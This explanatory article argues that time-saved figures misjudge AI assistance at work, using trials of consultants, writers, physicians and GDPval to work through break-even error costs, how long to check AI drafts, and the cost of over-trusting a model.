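# Why time-saved measures can mislead about whether AI assistance is actually good

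## What a time-saved figure counts and what it leaves out

Employers and researchers often judge AI assistance at work by the time it saves. A company may compare how long a job took before and after it adopted a chatbot or coding tool, ask staff to estimate the hours they gained, or count how many more tasks they finish in a week. These figures are useful, and some are large, but they measure how fast people finish work, not how good or necessary the work is. A draft finished sooner may contain mistakes that someone else finds later, and the extra tasks may be ones nobody much needed. Time-saved figures also count a tool as a loss when it does some good by making people slower and more careful.

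*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives the example of two analysts who each have to write a one-page brief with figures from three companies' filings, a job that takes 90 minutes by hand. Both use the same AI model. The first checks the model's draft against the filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The second reads the draft through and hands it over after 6 minutes without checking anything. The time saved is 56 minutes for the first analyst and 84 for the second.

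The second analyst saved more time. Time saved is the share of the unaided working time that a worker with assistance doesn't need before handing the work over. The first analyst saved 56 of the 90 minutes, or 62%, and the second saved 84, or 93%. But the second brief still contains two wrong figures. These are escaped errors, meaning mistakes that remain in the work at handover. Someone will have to find and correct them, and perhaps undo a decision based on them, and the time-saved figure leaves out all of that time. Lijo calls judging by time alone the stopwatch view and argues instead for a ledger view, which follows each way of working until someone uses the result and considers errors alongside time.

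### Where the clock starts and stops

The simplest measure is time on task, which is how long a person takes to do a defined piece of work. In an experiment, the clock usually starts when participants receive the task and stops when they submit it. The measure therefore includes writing the prompt, waiting for the model and any checking participants choose to do, but leaves out whatever happens when someone uses the result. It may also leave out time spent by people who never finish. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026), a randomized experiment with AI design tools, found a 20% time saving among participants who completed the tasks, so that figure excludes the time of anyone who gave up. It also combines groups that benefited on different tasks, since product managers saved time on the simpler tasks and product designers only on the hardest one.

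The percentage of time saved over many tasks also depends on whether you average the percentage changes or add up the minutes. Suppose AI stretches a 10-minute task to 12 minutes and cuts a 100-minute task to 80. The two percentages (20% up, 20% down) average to no change, but the total time falls by 18 minutes out of 110, or 16%. Lijo recommends adding up the minutes, because a manager who talks about saving hours means total hours.

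Call centres and chat desks use handle time, the time an agent spends on one customer contact. The Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *My Performance* (2025), a handbook page for its contact-centre software, calculates the average from talk time, hold time and the work the agent does after the call. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of support agents at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, timed each chat from start to end, in its example from the agent's greeting to the customer's goodbye. But the agents had between two and three chats open at once, and during an average chat of 466 seconds, the agent spent about 181 seconds in other chats. Chat duration therefore measures the customer's time rather than the agent's. If the customer comes back the next day about the same refund, the new chat is timed separately. A return about the same issue within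 a set number of days is a repeat contact, and at Alibaba 38% of chats led to one within three days.

Self-reported time saved is workers' own estimate, and nobody times a comparison group. For the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025), economists asked people who had used generative AI in the past week how many more hours the same work would have taken without it. In November 2024, the answers averaged 5.4% of working hours, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week, though the bank has since revised its 2024 figures. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports answers to a similar question from March 2026. A quarter of users said AI saved them less than an hour, 31% said one to two hours, and 30% said three hours or more. Another 10% said it saved no time, and 3% said it made their work take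 longer.

An average of self-reported time savings can depend heavily on a few people. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of Americans in the summer of 2026, found that the 9% of workers who reported saving eight or more hours a week accounted for more than half of all the hours saved.

Each respondent has to compare a real week with an imaginary one, and people can badly misjudge time even on small jobs. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants expected simple tasks to take 43 seconds with AI, but the tasks took 86. On the easy versions, people with AI were 10 seconds slower than people without it. Participants were guessing about tasks of a minute or so rather than recalling a working week, so the results give a reason to doubt the surveys but can't be used to correct them. A worker's estimate may account for later repairs that a stopwatch would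 miss, since someone who spent Thursday fixing Tuesday's AI draft can subtract that time. But it will leave out repairs by a colleague or client unless the worker hears about them.

A completion count is the number of tasks finished in a fixed period, such as chats closed in an hour or pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) merged in a week. It ignores how long each task took, and a task counts once someone marks it as done. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 support agents at a business software company and used resolutions per hour, the number of chats an agent successfully resolves in an hour. That number can rise because chats get shorter, because agents handle more of them at once, or because agents solve a larger share of the problems. Only the share solved has much to do with quality. Counting resolved chats is still stricter than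 counting closed ones, because a problem that the agent botches and the customer brings back counts as two closed chats.

### How a trial finds out what the AI changed

Timing people who use AI shows its effect only if you also know how the same sort of people would have worked without it. In a randomized trial, researchers assign the tool at random, and the people who don't get it are the control group. The two groups should then differ in skill and workload only by luck, so a difference in results too large for luck to explain comes from the tool. Alibaba gave its assistant to 2,895 randomly chosen agents for four weeks in early 2024, while 3,045 others continued without it.

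The lottery matters because agents who use an assistant heavily may already differ from those who don't. Ni and colleagues found that, among agents with access, those who had lower customer ratings and longer chats before the trial used the assistant more. Anyone comparing heavy users with non-users would have blamed the tool for slowness that was already there. The bias can also make a tool look better than it is. The company that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied introduced its assistant in stages, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, and their main analysis relies on that rollout rather than a lottery. Agents with the assistant resolved 2.5 chats an hour, against 1.7 for agents who never got it. But those who later got it were already resolving 2.0 before it arrived, so 0.3 of the 0.8 gap predated the assistant. The researchers had to remove such differences statistically, by tracking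 the same agents over time.

Even when a study assigns people to groups at random, chance affects the result, and a confidence interval shows how much. Researchers usually report a 95% interval, which comes from a method that would capture the true effect in about 95 of 100 repeats of the study. If the interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect. Lijo lists a trial that Goh and colleagues published in 2025, in which physicians with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, took 119 seconds longer per case than physicians without it. The interval ran from 17 to 221 seconds, so the slowdown was probably real, but its size was uncertain. The physicians with GPT-4 also scored 6.5% higher on their reasoning, with an interval from 2.7% to 10.2%. A hospital that judged the tool only by time saved would have rejected it despite the higher reasoning scores.

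The same change in a percentage can also sound small or large depending on how it is expressed. According to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, AI saved 1.6% of US working hours in late 2024 and 2.2% by mid-2026, based on workers' own estimates. That is a rise of 0.6 percentage points, but also a rise of 38%, because 2.2 is 38% more than 1.6. Confusing the two measures can be serious with error rates, where going from 2% wrong answers to 4% is a rise of only two percentage points but means twice as many wrong answers.

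### What belongs in the sum

A time figure is a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for the outcome people want, such as a correct picture of three companies from the brief or a solved problem from a support chat. Proxies are unavoidable, and even the better ones are imperfect. Alibaba counts a problem as solved if the customer doesn't return with it within three days, so a customer who gives up in disgust counts as a success. A proxy's usefulness depends on how closely it tracks the outcome, and AI can make it track less closely. When analysts wrote the brief by hand, a finished brief was decent evidence that somebody had opened the filings, because there was no other way to get the figures. Once a model writes the draft, a finished brief is no longer evidence of that. Pressure to save time can also make the proxy less reliable. TechTarget's *Average handle time (AHT)* warns that too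 much emphasis on short calls may lead agents to rush and leave the caller's issue unsolved.

To judge whether the assistance was worth having, then, you need a fuller sum:

**net benefit = time saved − later cost of escaped errors ± change in quality ± change in what gets worked on**

This accounting identity is true by definition, and it is useful because it keeps any of its terms from being left out. All four terms must be in the same unit, such as minutes or money, so time saved enters as an amount, not a percentage. Errors that someone must later fix count in the second term, so the quality term covers only the other ways the work is better or worse to use, such as sounder reasoning or a thinner analysis.

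The second analyst's 28-minute lead over the careful colleague disappears if each wrong figure takes 14 minutes to correct. Compared with a brief done by hand, and assuming that brief has no errors, the second analyst breaks even at 42 minutes per wrong figure, which uses up the whole 84-minute saving.

Timing a worker measures only how long they spend on the task. That includes the time spent checking, but not how many errors the checking caught. In principle someone could time the repairs too, but they happen days later and often go on another person's timesheet, where nothing connects them to the original task. Quality has to be judged by a person. Lijo recommends a blind audit, in which someone examines finished work from both groups without knowing who had AI.

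People also change which tasks they do once they have a new tool, which is even harder to account for. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, separates the tasks that fill a working day before AI is available from those that fill it afterwards. It expects the speedup on the old tasks to be no larger than the gain in value, and the speedup on the new tasks to be no smaller. If that is right, measuring time saved on the new tasks will tend to overstate the benefit, while measuring it on the old tasks will tend to understate it.

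There is a good case for relying on time, even with the other three terms out of reach. Time is easy to measure. Chat software logs it automatically, and surveys can ask about it. METR (2026) describes its own survey of AI use as cheap to run and useful for some questions that would otherwise be intractable. A blind audit, by contrast, needs experts to go through everyone's work. The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #2* points out that knowledge work has no single accepted measure of productivity, so there is often no realistic alternative to a time figure.

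Hours are also easier to compare across jobs than quality scores. The St. Louis Fed reported that workers in computing and mathematics saved 2.5% of their time and workers in personal services 0.4%, and it is hard to think of a quality score that would cover both a programmer and a hairdresser. Employers also pay for hours, and the bank's economists combined the reported savings with data on hours and wages to estimate a productivity gain of roughly 1.1% for the whole economy. They added that workers may quietly keep the saved time as leisure on the job, which is good for the workers but does not raise output.

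Speed is also sometimes part of what people want. A customer who gets the same refund in five minutes instead of nine is better off. Measured times can also reflect badly on AI, as they did for the participants who expected to take 43 seconds and took 86. Timing works best when quality is already fixed. If two ways of running a payroll produce the same correct payslips, and the staff would do the same things with the rest of their day, then the time saved captures nearly all of the difference between them.

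## Faster consultants who were more often wrong

A management consultant's report is harder to judge than a payslip, so a trial of AI in consulting has to grade the work as well as time it. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) graded and timed the work of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), about 7% of the firm's non-managerial consultants.

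They ran the trial in May and June 2023 with GPT-4, then the most capable model available. A working paper came out that September, and *Organization Science* published the final version in March 2026. Consultants with GPT-4 were faster in both exercises, but while their work was much better in one, they were much more often wrong in the other. The researchers call the boundary between these two kinds of task a jagged frontier, because tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it.

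### A task GPT-4 did well and a task it got wrong

The researchers gave 385 consultants an exercise about launching a new shoe and the other 373 a business case about a clothing company. Everyone first did a similar task without AI as a baseline. Within each exercise, the researchers then randomly assigned consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to prompt it. The consultants had reason to try hard, because taking part counted towards their annual bonus unless they finished in the bottom 5%, and BCG told supervisors who the top 20% were.

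The shoe exercise had 18 questions. Consultants had to list at least ten ideas for an underserved market, divide the footwear market into segments, write copy for a press release and draft a memo to inspire employees. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could produce good answers to such questions from simple prompts. No answer was simply right or wrong, so three business students graded each one from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used AI.

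Everyone had to stay for the full 90 minutes, so the researchers timed how long people took to reach the last question, which they had made especially long. Consultants without AI took 83.7 minutes. Those with GPT-4 took 60.6 minutes (28% less), and those who also had the guide took 64.9 (22% less). The two AI groups answered 91% and 93% of the questions, compared with 82% for the group without AI. Average grades were 4.4 without AI, 5.7 with GPT-4, and 5.9 with GPT-4 and the guide. The gains were larger for consultants who had done worse on the unaided task.

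Business students might just have been impressed by fluent writing, so the researchers also brought in design students with experience in footwear. On the full set of questions, these graders saw an even bigger improvement, 36% with GPT-4 and 39% with the guide. When they rated only the creativity of individual shoe ideas, the improvement shrank to 12% and 14%. The size of the gain depends on what people grade, but every set of graders preferred the work done with AI.

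For the business case, the researchers wanted a task that consultants would do well and GPT-4 would get wrong without a lot of human guidance. They adapted a case BCG uses in job interviews and tested it before the trial to make sure it was hard enough for the model. The consultants had to advise the chief executive of a company with three clothing brands, for men, women and children. They received a spreadsheet of financial data and interviews with company insiders. They had up to an hour to write a note of 500 to 750 words that named the brand with the most potential for revenue growth and suggested ways to improve it.

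The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer. GPT-4 tended to pick the wrong brand even when given both the spreadsheet and the interviews. Because one brand was correct, BCG consultants could mark each note right or wrong. Participants could submit as soon as they finished, so timing stopped at submission.

| Business case | Average time | Correct | Time saved | Extra wrong answers |
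|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 37.7 min | 84.5% | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 30.9 min | 70.6% | 6.8 min (18%) | 13.9 points |
| GPT-4 and prompting guide | 26.2 min | 60.0% | 11.5 min (30%) | 24.5 points |

The share of notes with wrong answers rose from 15.5% without AI to 29.4% with GPT-4 and 40.0% with GPT-4 and the guide. The article's abstract describes consultants in the two AI groups combined as "19% less likely" to be correct, but the body of the article makes clear that this means 19 percentage points. The share of correct answers fell from 84.5% to about 65%, a relative drop of 23%.

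Consultants with the guide saved 30% of their time on the business case and 22% on the shoe exercise. A manager who looked only at the hours would conclude that GPT-4 with the guide was better suited to the business case, when it was better suited to the shoe exercise. The guide may even have made consultants less accurate on the business case, although the difference in correct answers between the two AI groups could be chance. If the guide made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up about 8% of the time (p = 0.08).

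Reading the notes wouldn't necessarily have helped the manager, and a chief executive who judged them by the quality of the argument might well have preferred the wrong advice. Other graders, who didn't know which brand was correct, scored each note from 1 to 10 for clarity, coherence and persuasiveness. The average was 5.9 without AI, 6.9 with GPT-4 and 7.3 with both GPT-4 and the guide. AI raised the scores of wrong notes too. The researchers' estimates, adjusted for differences between the consultants, imply that wrong notes written with AI scored about 7, while correct notes written without it scored 6. This comparison is rough because only 20 consultants in the group without AI got the answer wrong.

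### How much a wrong answer can cost before the saving disappears

Whether saving 11.5 minutes is worth a 24.5-point rise in wrong answers depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Lijo proposes reporting time saved alongside excess escaped errors, and working out how much harm an error must do for the two to cancel out. Excess escaped errors are the share of work handed over with an error in it when people have AI, minus the same share when they don't. This number is negative if AI helps people catch their own mistakes.

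Measuring both time and errors is often enough to judge an AI tool. The tool is worth using if people are faster with it and make no more errors, provided that it doesn't cost too much. It isn't worth using if they are slower and make no fewer errors. You only have to weigh time against errors when one improves and the other gets worse.

To do that, let *T* be the average time a task takes without AI, *s* the share of that time saved, *e* the excess escaped errors per task, and *c* the later cost of one escaped error in minutes. Each task then saves *sT* minutes before handover and costs an average of *ec* minutes afterwards, so the net saving is *sT* − *ec*. This is zero when *c* equals *sT*/*e*, which is the break-even error cost:

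**break-even error cost = minutes saved per task ÷ extra errors per task**

Consultants with GPT-4 and the prompting guide saved about 47 minutes per additional wrong answer (11.5 ÷ 0.245), and those with GPT-4 alone saved about 49 (6.8 ÷ 0.139). Over a hundred notes, the consultants with the guide would save about 19 hours and produce 24 or 25 more wrong recommendations. They would still save time overall if dealing with each one takes less than 47 minutes. The two ratios are close because the consultants with the guide saved about 70% more time than those without it and also made about 75% more additional errors.

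If we use the 95% confidence interval for the extra errors and treat the time saved as exact, the break-even time lost per error could be anywhere from 33 to 83 minutes with the guide, and from 28 minutes to a little over three hours with GPT-4 alone. These estimates are too imprecise for the difference between 47 and 49 minutes to be meaningful.

A client would probably find 47 minutes very little. Writing the note again by hand takes 37.7 minutes on average, which leaves about nine minutes to notice that the recommendation was wrong, tell the client and undo anything the chief executive had done about it. The new note also has a 15.5% chance of being wrong. If the company has already moved its marketing budget to the wrong brand, nobody can fix that in 47 minutes, or in three hours. Lijo doubts that many clients would accept that trade.

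The consulting firm might feel differently, because it benefits from the saved time while the client lives with the bad advice. Trading accuracy for speed is also sometimes reasonable. If the note is a starting point for a meeting that afternoon with people who know the company well, someone may spot the mistake in five minutes.

Lijo lets each reader decide how serious an error is, since a wrong figure in a board memo is worse than a wrong colour on a slide. The method comes from health economics, where analysts divide the extra cost of a treatment by the extra health it brings, then ask whether that price is worth paying. Lijo uses minutes in place of money and errors in place of health.

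The calculation uses an average cost *c*, even though one error that loses a major client can outweigh dozens that are easily fixed. It also leaves out the AI groups' better writing, which has some value in the notes that were correct.

### Writers who got faster and better, and physicians who got slower and better

Speed and quality often improve together, as they did in the shoe exercise. Noy and Zhang found the same in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a study of 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers, managers and data analysts. In January and February 2023, each participant did two writing tasks typical of their occupation, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email. Half of them, chosen at random, got access to ChatGPT before the second task. It then ran on GPT-3.5, the model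 before GPT-4.

People without ChatGPT took an average of 27 minutes on the second task, and people with it took 11 minutes (40%) less. Experienced professionals from the same occupations, who didn't know which texts involved ChatGPT, graded its users' work 18% higher. ChatGPT users did better on both measures, so a manager who had looked only at the time would have reached the right conclusion.

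But the way people saved that time would be risky in other work. A third of those with access reported submitting ChatGPT's first answer unedited. Another 53% said they edited it, but they averaged only 3.3 active minutes after pasting in the text, and people who spent longer didn't get higher grades. This did no visible harm because the tasks called for clear, persuasive and fairly generic writing, not precise facts. Noy and Zhang considered requiring factual accuracy but thought it would make the tasks artificial or too expensive to grade. They expected fact-checking to reduce the time saved in real jobs. So their trial is good evidence that ChatGPT improved the writing, but it can't rule out extra factual errors.

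People can also spend more time with AI and do better work, as in the trial where physicians took 119 seconds longer per case with GPT-4. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, gave 92 physicians up to five written cases in an hour and asked what they would do next for the patient. For example, they might have to decide whether to biopsy a lung nodule found by chance, which depends partly on whether the patient is likely to return for a later appointment. Half of the physicians could use GPT-4 alongside their normal reference sources. The researchers told everyone to put good answers ahead of finishing all the cases.

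Physicians with GPT-4 earned 43.0% of the available points, compared with 35.7% for those without it. After adjusting for differences between physicians and cases, the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Goh and colleagues suggest that consulting the model may have served as a "time out" for physicians to consider the patient's circumstances. If so, the extra two minutes contributed to the higher scores.

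When people are slower but make fewer errors, the break-even error cost works in reverse, and the tool is worth using if an error does more harm than losing that amount of time. If two extra minutes per case prevented one mistake in every 50 cases, the break-even error cost would be 100 minutes, and a serious medical mistake does far more harm than losing 100 minutes. The real figure is unknown because the graders awarded points for reasonable answers and took none away for wrong ones, so the score can't be converted into mistakes avoided. Longer answers may also have scored higher just by mentioning more things, as Goh and colleagues acknowledge.

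Physicians don't always do better with a model, either. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review from October 2026, covers another trial, in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the confidence interval for the difference ran from −4 to 8 points. So of two trials with the same model and similar participants, one showed a clear improvement and the other had a result compatible with no effect.

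### What one hard task and a 2023 model can show

The researchers chose BCG's business case because GPT-4 did badly on it, so the drop of 19 percentage points in accuracy doesn't measure how often AI misleads consultants. An easier case might have produced no drop. Estimating the effect on a consultant's whole job would require grading work on a representative sample of the job's tasks, but this trial had a single hard task, which Dell'Acqua and colleagues call an inherent limitation. Their result shows that skilled people can become faster and less accurate with AI on work much like their own, and that the time saved can look good while accuracy falls.

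Choosing the task before the trial was still much better than choosing it afterwards. If researchers test many tasks and then label the worst results as beyond the model's abilities, some of those results will be due to chance, and the harm will look greater than it is. Lijo singles out the BCG trial as one that avoided this problem. The record is slightly incomplete, though, because the plan the researchers filed before the trial didn't describe the tasks in detail or mention a frontier. Readers therefore have to rely on the article's account of how they picked the hard case.

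Dell'Acqua and colleagues warn that results could differ in jobs that reward speed. The consultants were early in their careers, and BCG doesn't consider how long work took when it evaluates staff, as long as they meet the deadline. It is unclear why the consultants accepted the wrong answer. Harvard D3's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), a summary from the institute where several of the researchers work, attributes it to over-reliance on the model, but Lijo points out that people with little at stake might also not check carefully.

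The numbers are the part of the trial that is out of date. The figure of 47 minutes per wrong answer applies to GPT-4 as of April 2023, and models have improved a lot since. Lijo had Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from Anthropic, draft 140 briefs of the kind the two analysts had to write. An automatic check against the filings found no mistakes introduced by the model, which puts its error rate on such briefs below 2.1% with 95% confidence. Copying figures from filings is simpler than weighing interviews against a spreadsheet, so this doesn't settle how a 2026 model would do on BCG's case.

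The formula will still apply as models improve, and a better model could change the decision a lot. If consultants still saved 11.5 minutes per note but made only one extra error per hundred notes, the firm would break even at about 19 hours lost per error instead of 47 minutes, which many firms could reasonably accept.

Newer trials of professional work mostly report gains in both speed and quality, but better models don't necessarily improve both. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work without AI or with one of 13 models of different ages and sizes. Expert graders gave work done with AI an average of 3.9 out of 7, compared with 3.3 for work done without it, and people using AI also finished sooner. Tasks took about 8% less time for each year newer the model was.

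Merali then compared the quality of work done with weaker and stronger models, using only the analysis and writing tasks. Models working alone earned steadily higher grades the more computing power had been used to train them, and the best averaged more than 6. People working with a model's help averaged about 4.35, whichever model they had. A company that upgraded its model and measured only time would have seen steady progress, even though its employees' work got no better.

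Merali concludes that people improved weak models' drafts and made strong models' drafts worse. If that is right, their mistake was almost the opposite of the one in the BCG trial, where consultants kept an answer they should have changed. But participants may also have given the models poorer instructions than the researchers did, or stopped once the work seemed good enough for the bonus, which required a grade of at least 5 out of 7. Most participants came from an online recruitment platform, and they used plain chatbots with limited access to other tools, so people working with current AI agents might do better. The grades also don't measure how many reports reached a wrong conclusion, which is the number needed to calculate a break-even error cost.

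Some more recent experiments may come closer. *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work*, an entry in the AEA RCT Registry, describes an experiment by Harvard Business School researchers, scheduled for February 2026, on how the design of AI agents affects quality and productivity in a large company. Analysis Group, an economic consulting firm, has launched a randomized experiment on systematic literature reviews, which aim to find and assess all the research on a question. These reviews are a good test of the tradeoff between time and errors because someone can check the finished review for studies it missed or misreported.

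Users of better models also still need to know which tasks the models will get wrong. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively if its users can't predict where it will fail. Suppose a model makes mistakes in 2% of a firm's reports. If those are all reports that rely on interviews, consultants can write them themselves and use the model for everything else. But if the firm can't tell which reports are likely to have mistakes, it has to check every report or accept that one in fifty will be wrong.

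## The time it takes to check AI output

A firm that can't tell which AI-written reports contain mistakes can check all of them, but the checking uses up some of the time the AI saved. Suppose checking a report takes a quarter as long as writing one. Then someone who checks every report can work at most four times as fast as before, even if the AI writes each draft instantly and never makes a mistake. Lijo compares this limit to Amdahl's law in computing. Speeding up one part of a job doesn't shorten the other parts, so they limit how fast the whole job can get.

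### How review shrinks GPT-5's speedup

GDPval is OpenAI's test of how well AI models do professional work, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experienced professionals from 44 occupations wrote the tasks based on their own jobs. *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (September 2025), OpenAI's announcement of the test, described the best models as "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper than industry experts". It then noted that these figures covered only the model's running time and fees, not human oversight.

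*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a technical paper from OpenAI, gives the figures needed to account for review time. Experts needed an average of 404 minutes per task, by their own estimates, which other professionals checked. GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes, which was 90 times faster. Reviewing a draft took 109 minutes. In blind comparisons, graders preferred GPT-5's work to the expert's 39% of the time.

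The researchers then imagined an expert who asks GPT-5 for a draft, reviews it, and does the whole task by hand if the draft isn't good enough. If 39% of drafts pass, the average time is:

**4.5 + 109 + (0.61 × 404) ≈ 360 minutes**

That is 1.12 times as fast as working alone, a time saving of 11%. The expert could also keep requesting new drafts until one passes. Each attempt takes 113.5 minutes and the expert would need 2.6 attempts on average, for a total of 291 minutes, or 1.39 times as fast.

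| Model | Speed of drafting alone | Drafts preferred to the expert's | Speed with review, redoing failed drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 327× | 12.5% | 0.87× |
| o4-mini | 186× | 29.1% | 1.02× |
| o3 | 161× | 35.2% | 1.08× |
| GPT-5 | 90× | 39.0% | 1.12× |

GPT-4o produced drafts faster than the other models but was the worst to work with. An expert who relied on it would have taken longer than one who ignored it, because seven in eight of its drafts failed and each draft still took 109 minutes to review. Getting a draft from GPT-5 and reviewing it takes 28% of the time the expert would need to do the task alone, so asking for a draft saves time only if at least 28% of drafts pass.

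Redoing every failed draft from scratch is a pessimistic assumption. Lijo also works out the most optimistic case, in which failed drafts take no time to fix. The expert then needs only the 113.5 minutes for drafting and review, and works 3.56 times as fast. So on these numbers, the true speedup is between 1.12 and 3.56. Even if drafts were instant, the upper limit would rise only to 3.7.

Where GPT-5 falls in that range depends on how many of the failed drafts were still usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate the drafts that lost to the human version, and the most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". An expert who redid only that share of the losing drafts would work about 2.2 times as fast, but would hand over some work a little worse than their own.

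The 109 minutes is also only a rough guide to review time in a real job. The graders were judging a task they hadn't graded before, and someone who sees similar drafts every week would probably be quicker. The comparison also leaves out review of the expert's own work, although a supervisor would often review that too. The 404 minutes is uncertain as well, because another table in the paper gives an average of 9.5 hours for the same 220 tasks. With that figure, the upper limit would be about 5 instead of 3.56.

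Newer models produce much better drafts. *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (OpenAI, December 2025) reported that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professionals in 70.9% of comparisons, up from 38.8% for GPT-5. But it drafted only "more than 11 times" as fast as an expert, or up to 37 minutes per draft. If review still takes 109 minutes and the expert accepts drafts rated as ties, the expert would work at least 1.5 times as fast as without AI, compared with 1.12 times for GPT-5. GPT-5.2 would save more time despite drafting more slowly, because the expert would redo fewer drafts. OpenAI later reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, which on the same assumptions would make an expert up to 2.4 times as fast.

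Those estimates apply an old review time to newer models. Patwardhan and colleagues kept the 109-minute figure and the original speed table in the version of their paper for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. Reviewing a better draft might take less time because there is less to fix, or more because the remaining mistakes are harder to see.

### How long a draft is worth checking

GDPval's calculation treats review as a fixed amount of time that catches every problem. But people choose how long to check, and the longer they spend, the fewer errors they miss. Lijo worked out how long they should spend checking to minimise the total time a task takes, including time that other people later lose to its errors.

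Lijo first works out the chance of finding an error, assuming that a draft contains at most one that matters and that finding it takes 5 minutes on average. The chance of finding it within *V* minutes is then 1 − *e*^(−*V*/5). Five minutes of checking would catch 63% of errors, ten minutes 86%, and fifteen minutes 95%, so each extra minute adds less than the one before. The formula comes from search theory, which the US Navy used in the 1940s to plan searches.

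Next come the costs. In Lijo's example, an error takes 10 minutes to repair if the worker finds it and 600 minutes to deal with if it escapes. Finding one therefore saves 590 minutes. If a share *q* of drafts contain an error, the expected cost of checking, repairs and escaped errors is:

**expected minutes = *V* + *q* × (chance of finding it × 10 + chance of missing it × 600)**

Checking is worthwhile for as long as another minute of it saves more than a minute later. At the start, the chance of finding an error that is there is about one in five per minute. Each minute of checking therefore saves about *q* × 590 ÷ 5, or 118*q*, minutes. This is more than one minute only if *q* is above 1/118, or about 0.85%. With a more reliable model than that, it doesn't pay to check at all. In general:

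**error rate below which checking doesn't pay = average time to find an error ÷ (cost if it escapes − cost of repair)**

The threshold depends heavily on the stakes. If an escaped error took only 30 minutes to deal with, the threshold would be 25% (5 ÷ 20), and the worker could send out drafts from quite a bad model without checking them.

If the error rate is above the threshold, the worker should keep checking until the chance that the draft contains an error they have missed falls to the threshold. In the example, this takes 5 × ln(*q* ÷ 0.85%) minutes, where *q* is the error rate and ln is the natural logarithm. If 20% of drafts contain errors, the worker should spend about 16 minutes checking each one.

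### What it costs to trust a model too much

Over-trust means believing that the AI makes fewer errors than it does, and so checking too little. Suppose a second worker uses the same model but thinks it makes errors in only 2% of drafts. The same formula tells this worker to check for just over 4 minutes. The expected minutes per task for the two workers are:

| | Knows the error rate is 20% | Believes it is 2% |
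|---|---|---|
| Checking | 15.8 | 4.3 |
| Repairing errors found | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Dealing with escaped errors later | 5.1 | 50.8 |
| **Total** | **22.8** | **56.3** |

The over-trusting worker hands over each task about 12 minutes sooner, mostly because they spend less time checking and partly because they repair fewer errors. But errors go undetected in 8.5% of tasks instead of 0.85%, which adds another 46 minutes per task. Over-trust therefore increases the total time by about 33 minutes per task, while any measure that stops at handover shows a 12-minute saving.

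This behaviour saves time overall only if an escaped error loses less than about 160 minutes (12.3 extra minutes saved for every 0.076 extra errors), but here each one loses 600. The extra 33 minutes lost is the same at any true error rate above 8.5%, including the 20% used here. Below 8.5%, a worker who underestimates the rate tenfold thinks it is under 0.85% and doesn't check at all, and the loss is smaller because there are fewer errors to miss.

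Trusting the model too little does much less harm than trusting it too much. A worker who thinks the error rate is ten times higher than it is checks for 11.5 minutes too long but catches some extra errors, so the net loss is about 7 minutes per task. If you don't know how reliable a model is, it is therefore better to overestimate its error rate than to underestimate it. A company that ranks its staff by time saved will still put the cautious worker at the bottom.

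### Why a better model may not reduce errors

Suppose the company replaces the model that makes errors in 20% of drafts with one that makes them in 2%, and the workers know both rates. They should cut their checking from 15.8 minutes to 4.3. The work gets faster but no more accurate, because the share of tasks in which errors escape is still 0.85%. Accuracy improves only once the model's error rate is below 0.85%, when the workers stop checking and all its errors get through.

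This happens because workers with better drafts need to check less. They stop when the remaining error rate is low enough that another minute of checking isn't worthwhile. That threshold depends on how hard errors are to find and how much harm they do, not on how many the model made. Each tenfold drop in the model's error rate saves the same 11.5 minutes, as long as the rate stays above the threshold. If the stakes are high enough to put the threshold below 0.1%, going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy saves as much checking time as going from 90% to 99%, even though the first improvement looks much smaller on a chart of test scores.

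The result depends on several assumptions, most importantly that workers know the error rate and adjust to it. If they kept checking for 15.8 minutes out of habit after the upgrade, they would miss errors in only 0.085% of tasks, so the upgrade would improve accuracy but save almost no time. The result also requires that workers care about losses to other people and that their repairs don't introduce new errors.

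For the rate of escaped errors to stay constant as the model improves, the chance of finding an error also has to follow the curve Lijo assumes. Lijo tried other curves, on which errors get easier or harder to find as checking goes on. The over-trusting worker was never slower and never let fewer errors through, and this holds for any curve.

It also matters whether workers stop checking as soon as they find an error. If they do, errors get through in 0.60% of tasks when the model makes them in 30% of drafts, and in 0.84% when it makes them in 2%, so slightly more would get through with a better model. If the errors a better model still makes are harder to spot, the threshold rises and more of them get through. But some checks can be exhaustive. Someone who looks up every figure in a brief with nine figures will miss very little.

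Making errors easier to find improves both speed and accuracy in this example. If the model links each figure to its source page, and this cuts the average time to find an error from 5 minutes to 2.5, the threshold halves to 0.42%. With errors in 20% of drafts, the worker would check for under 10 minutes instead of 16 and let half as many errors through. Lijo has not tested either prediction on people, so the claim that better models make work faster rather than more accurate is still theoretical.

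### A test with AI reviewers

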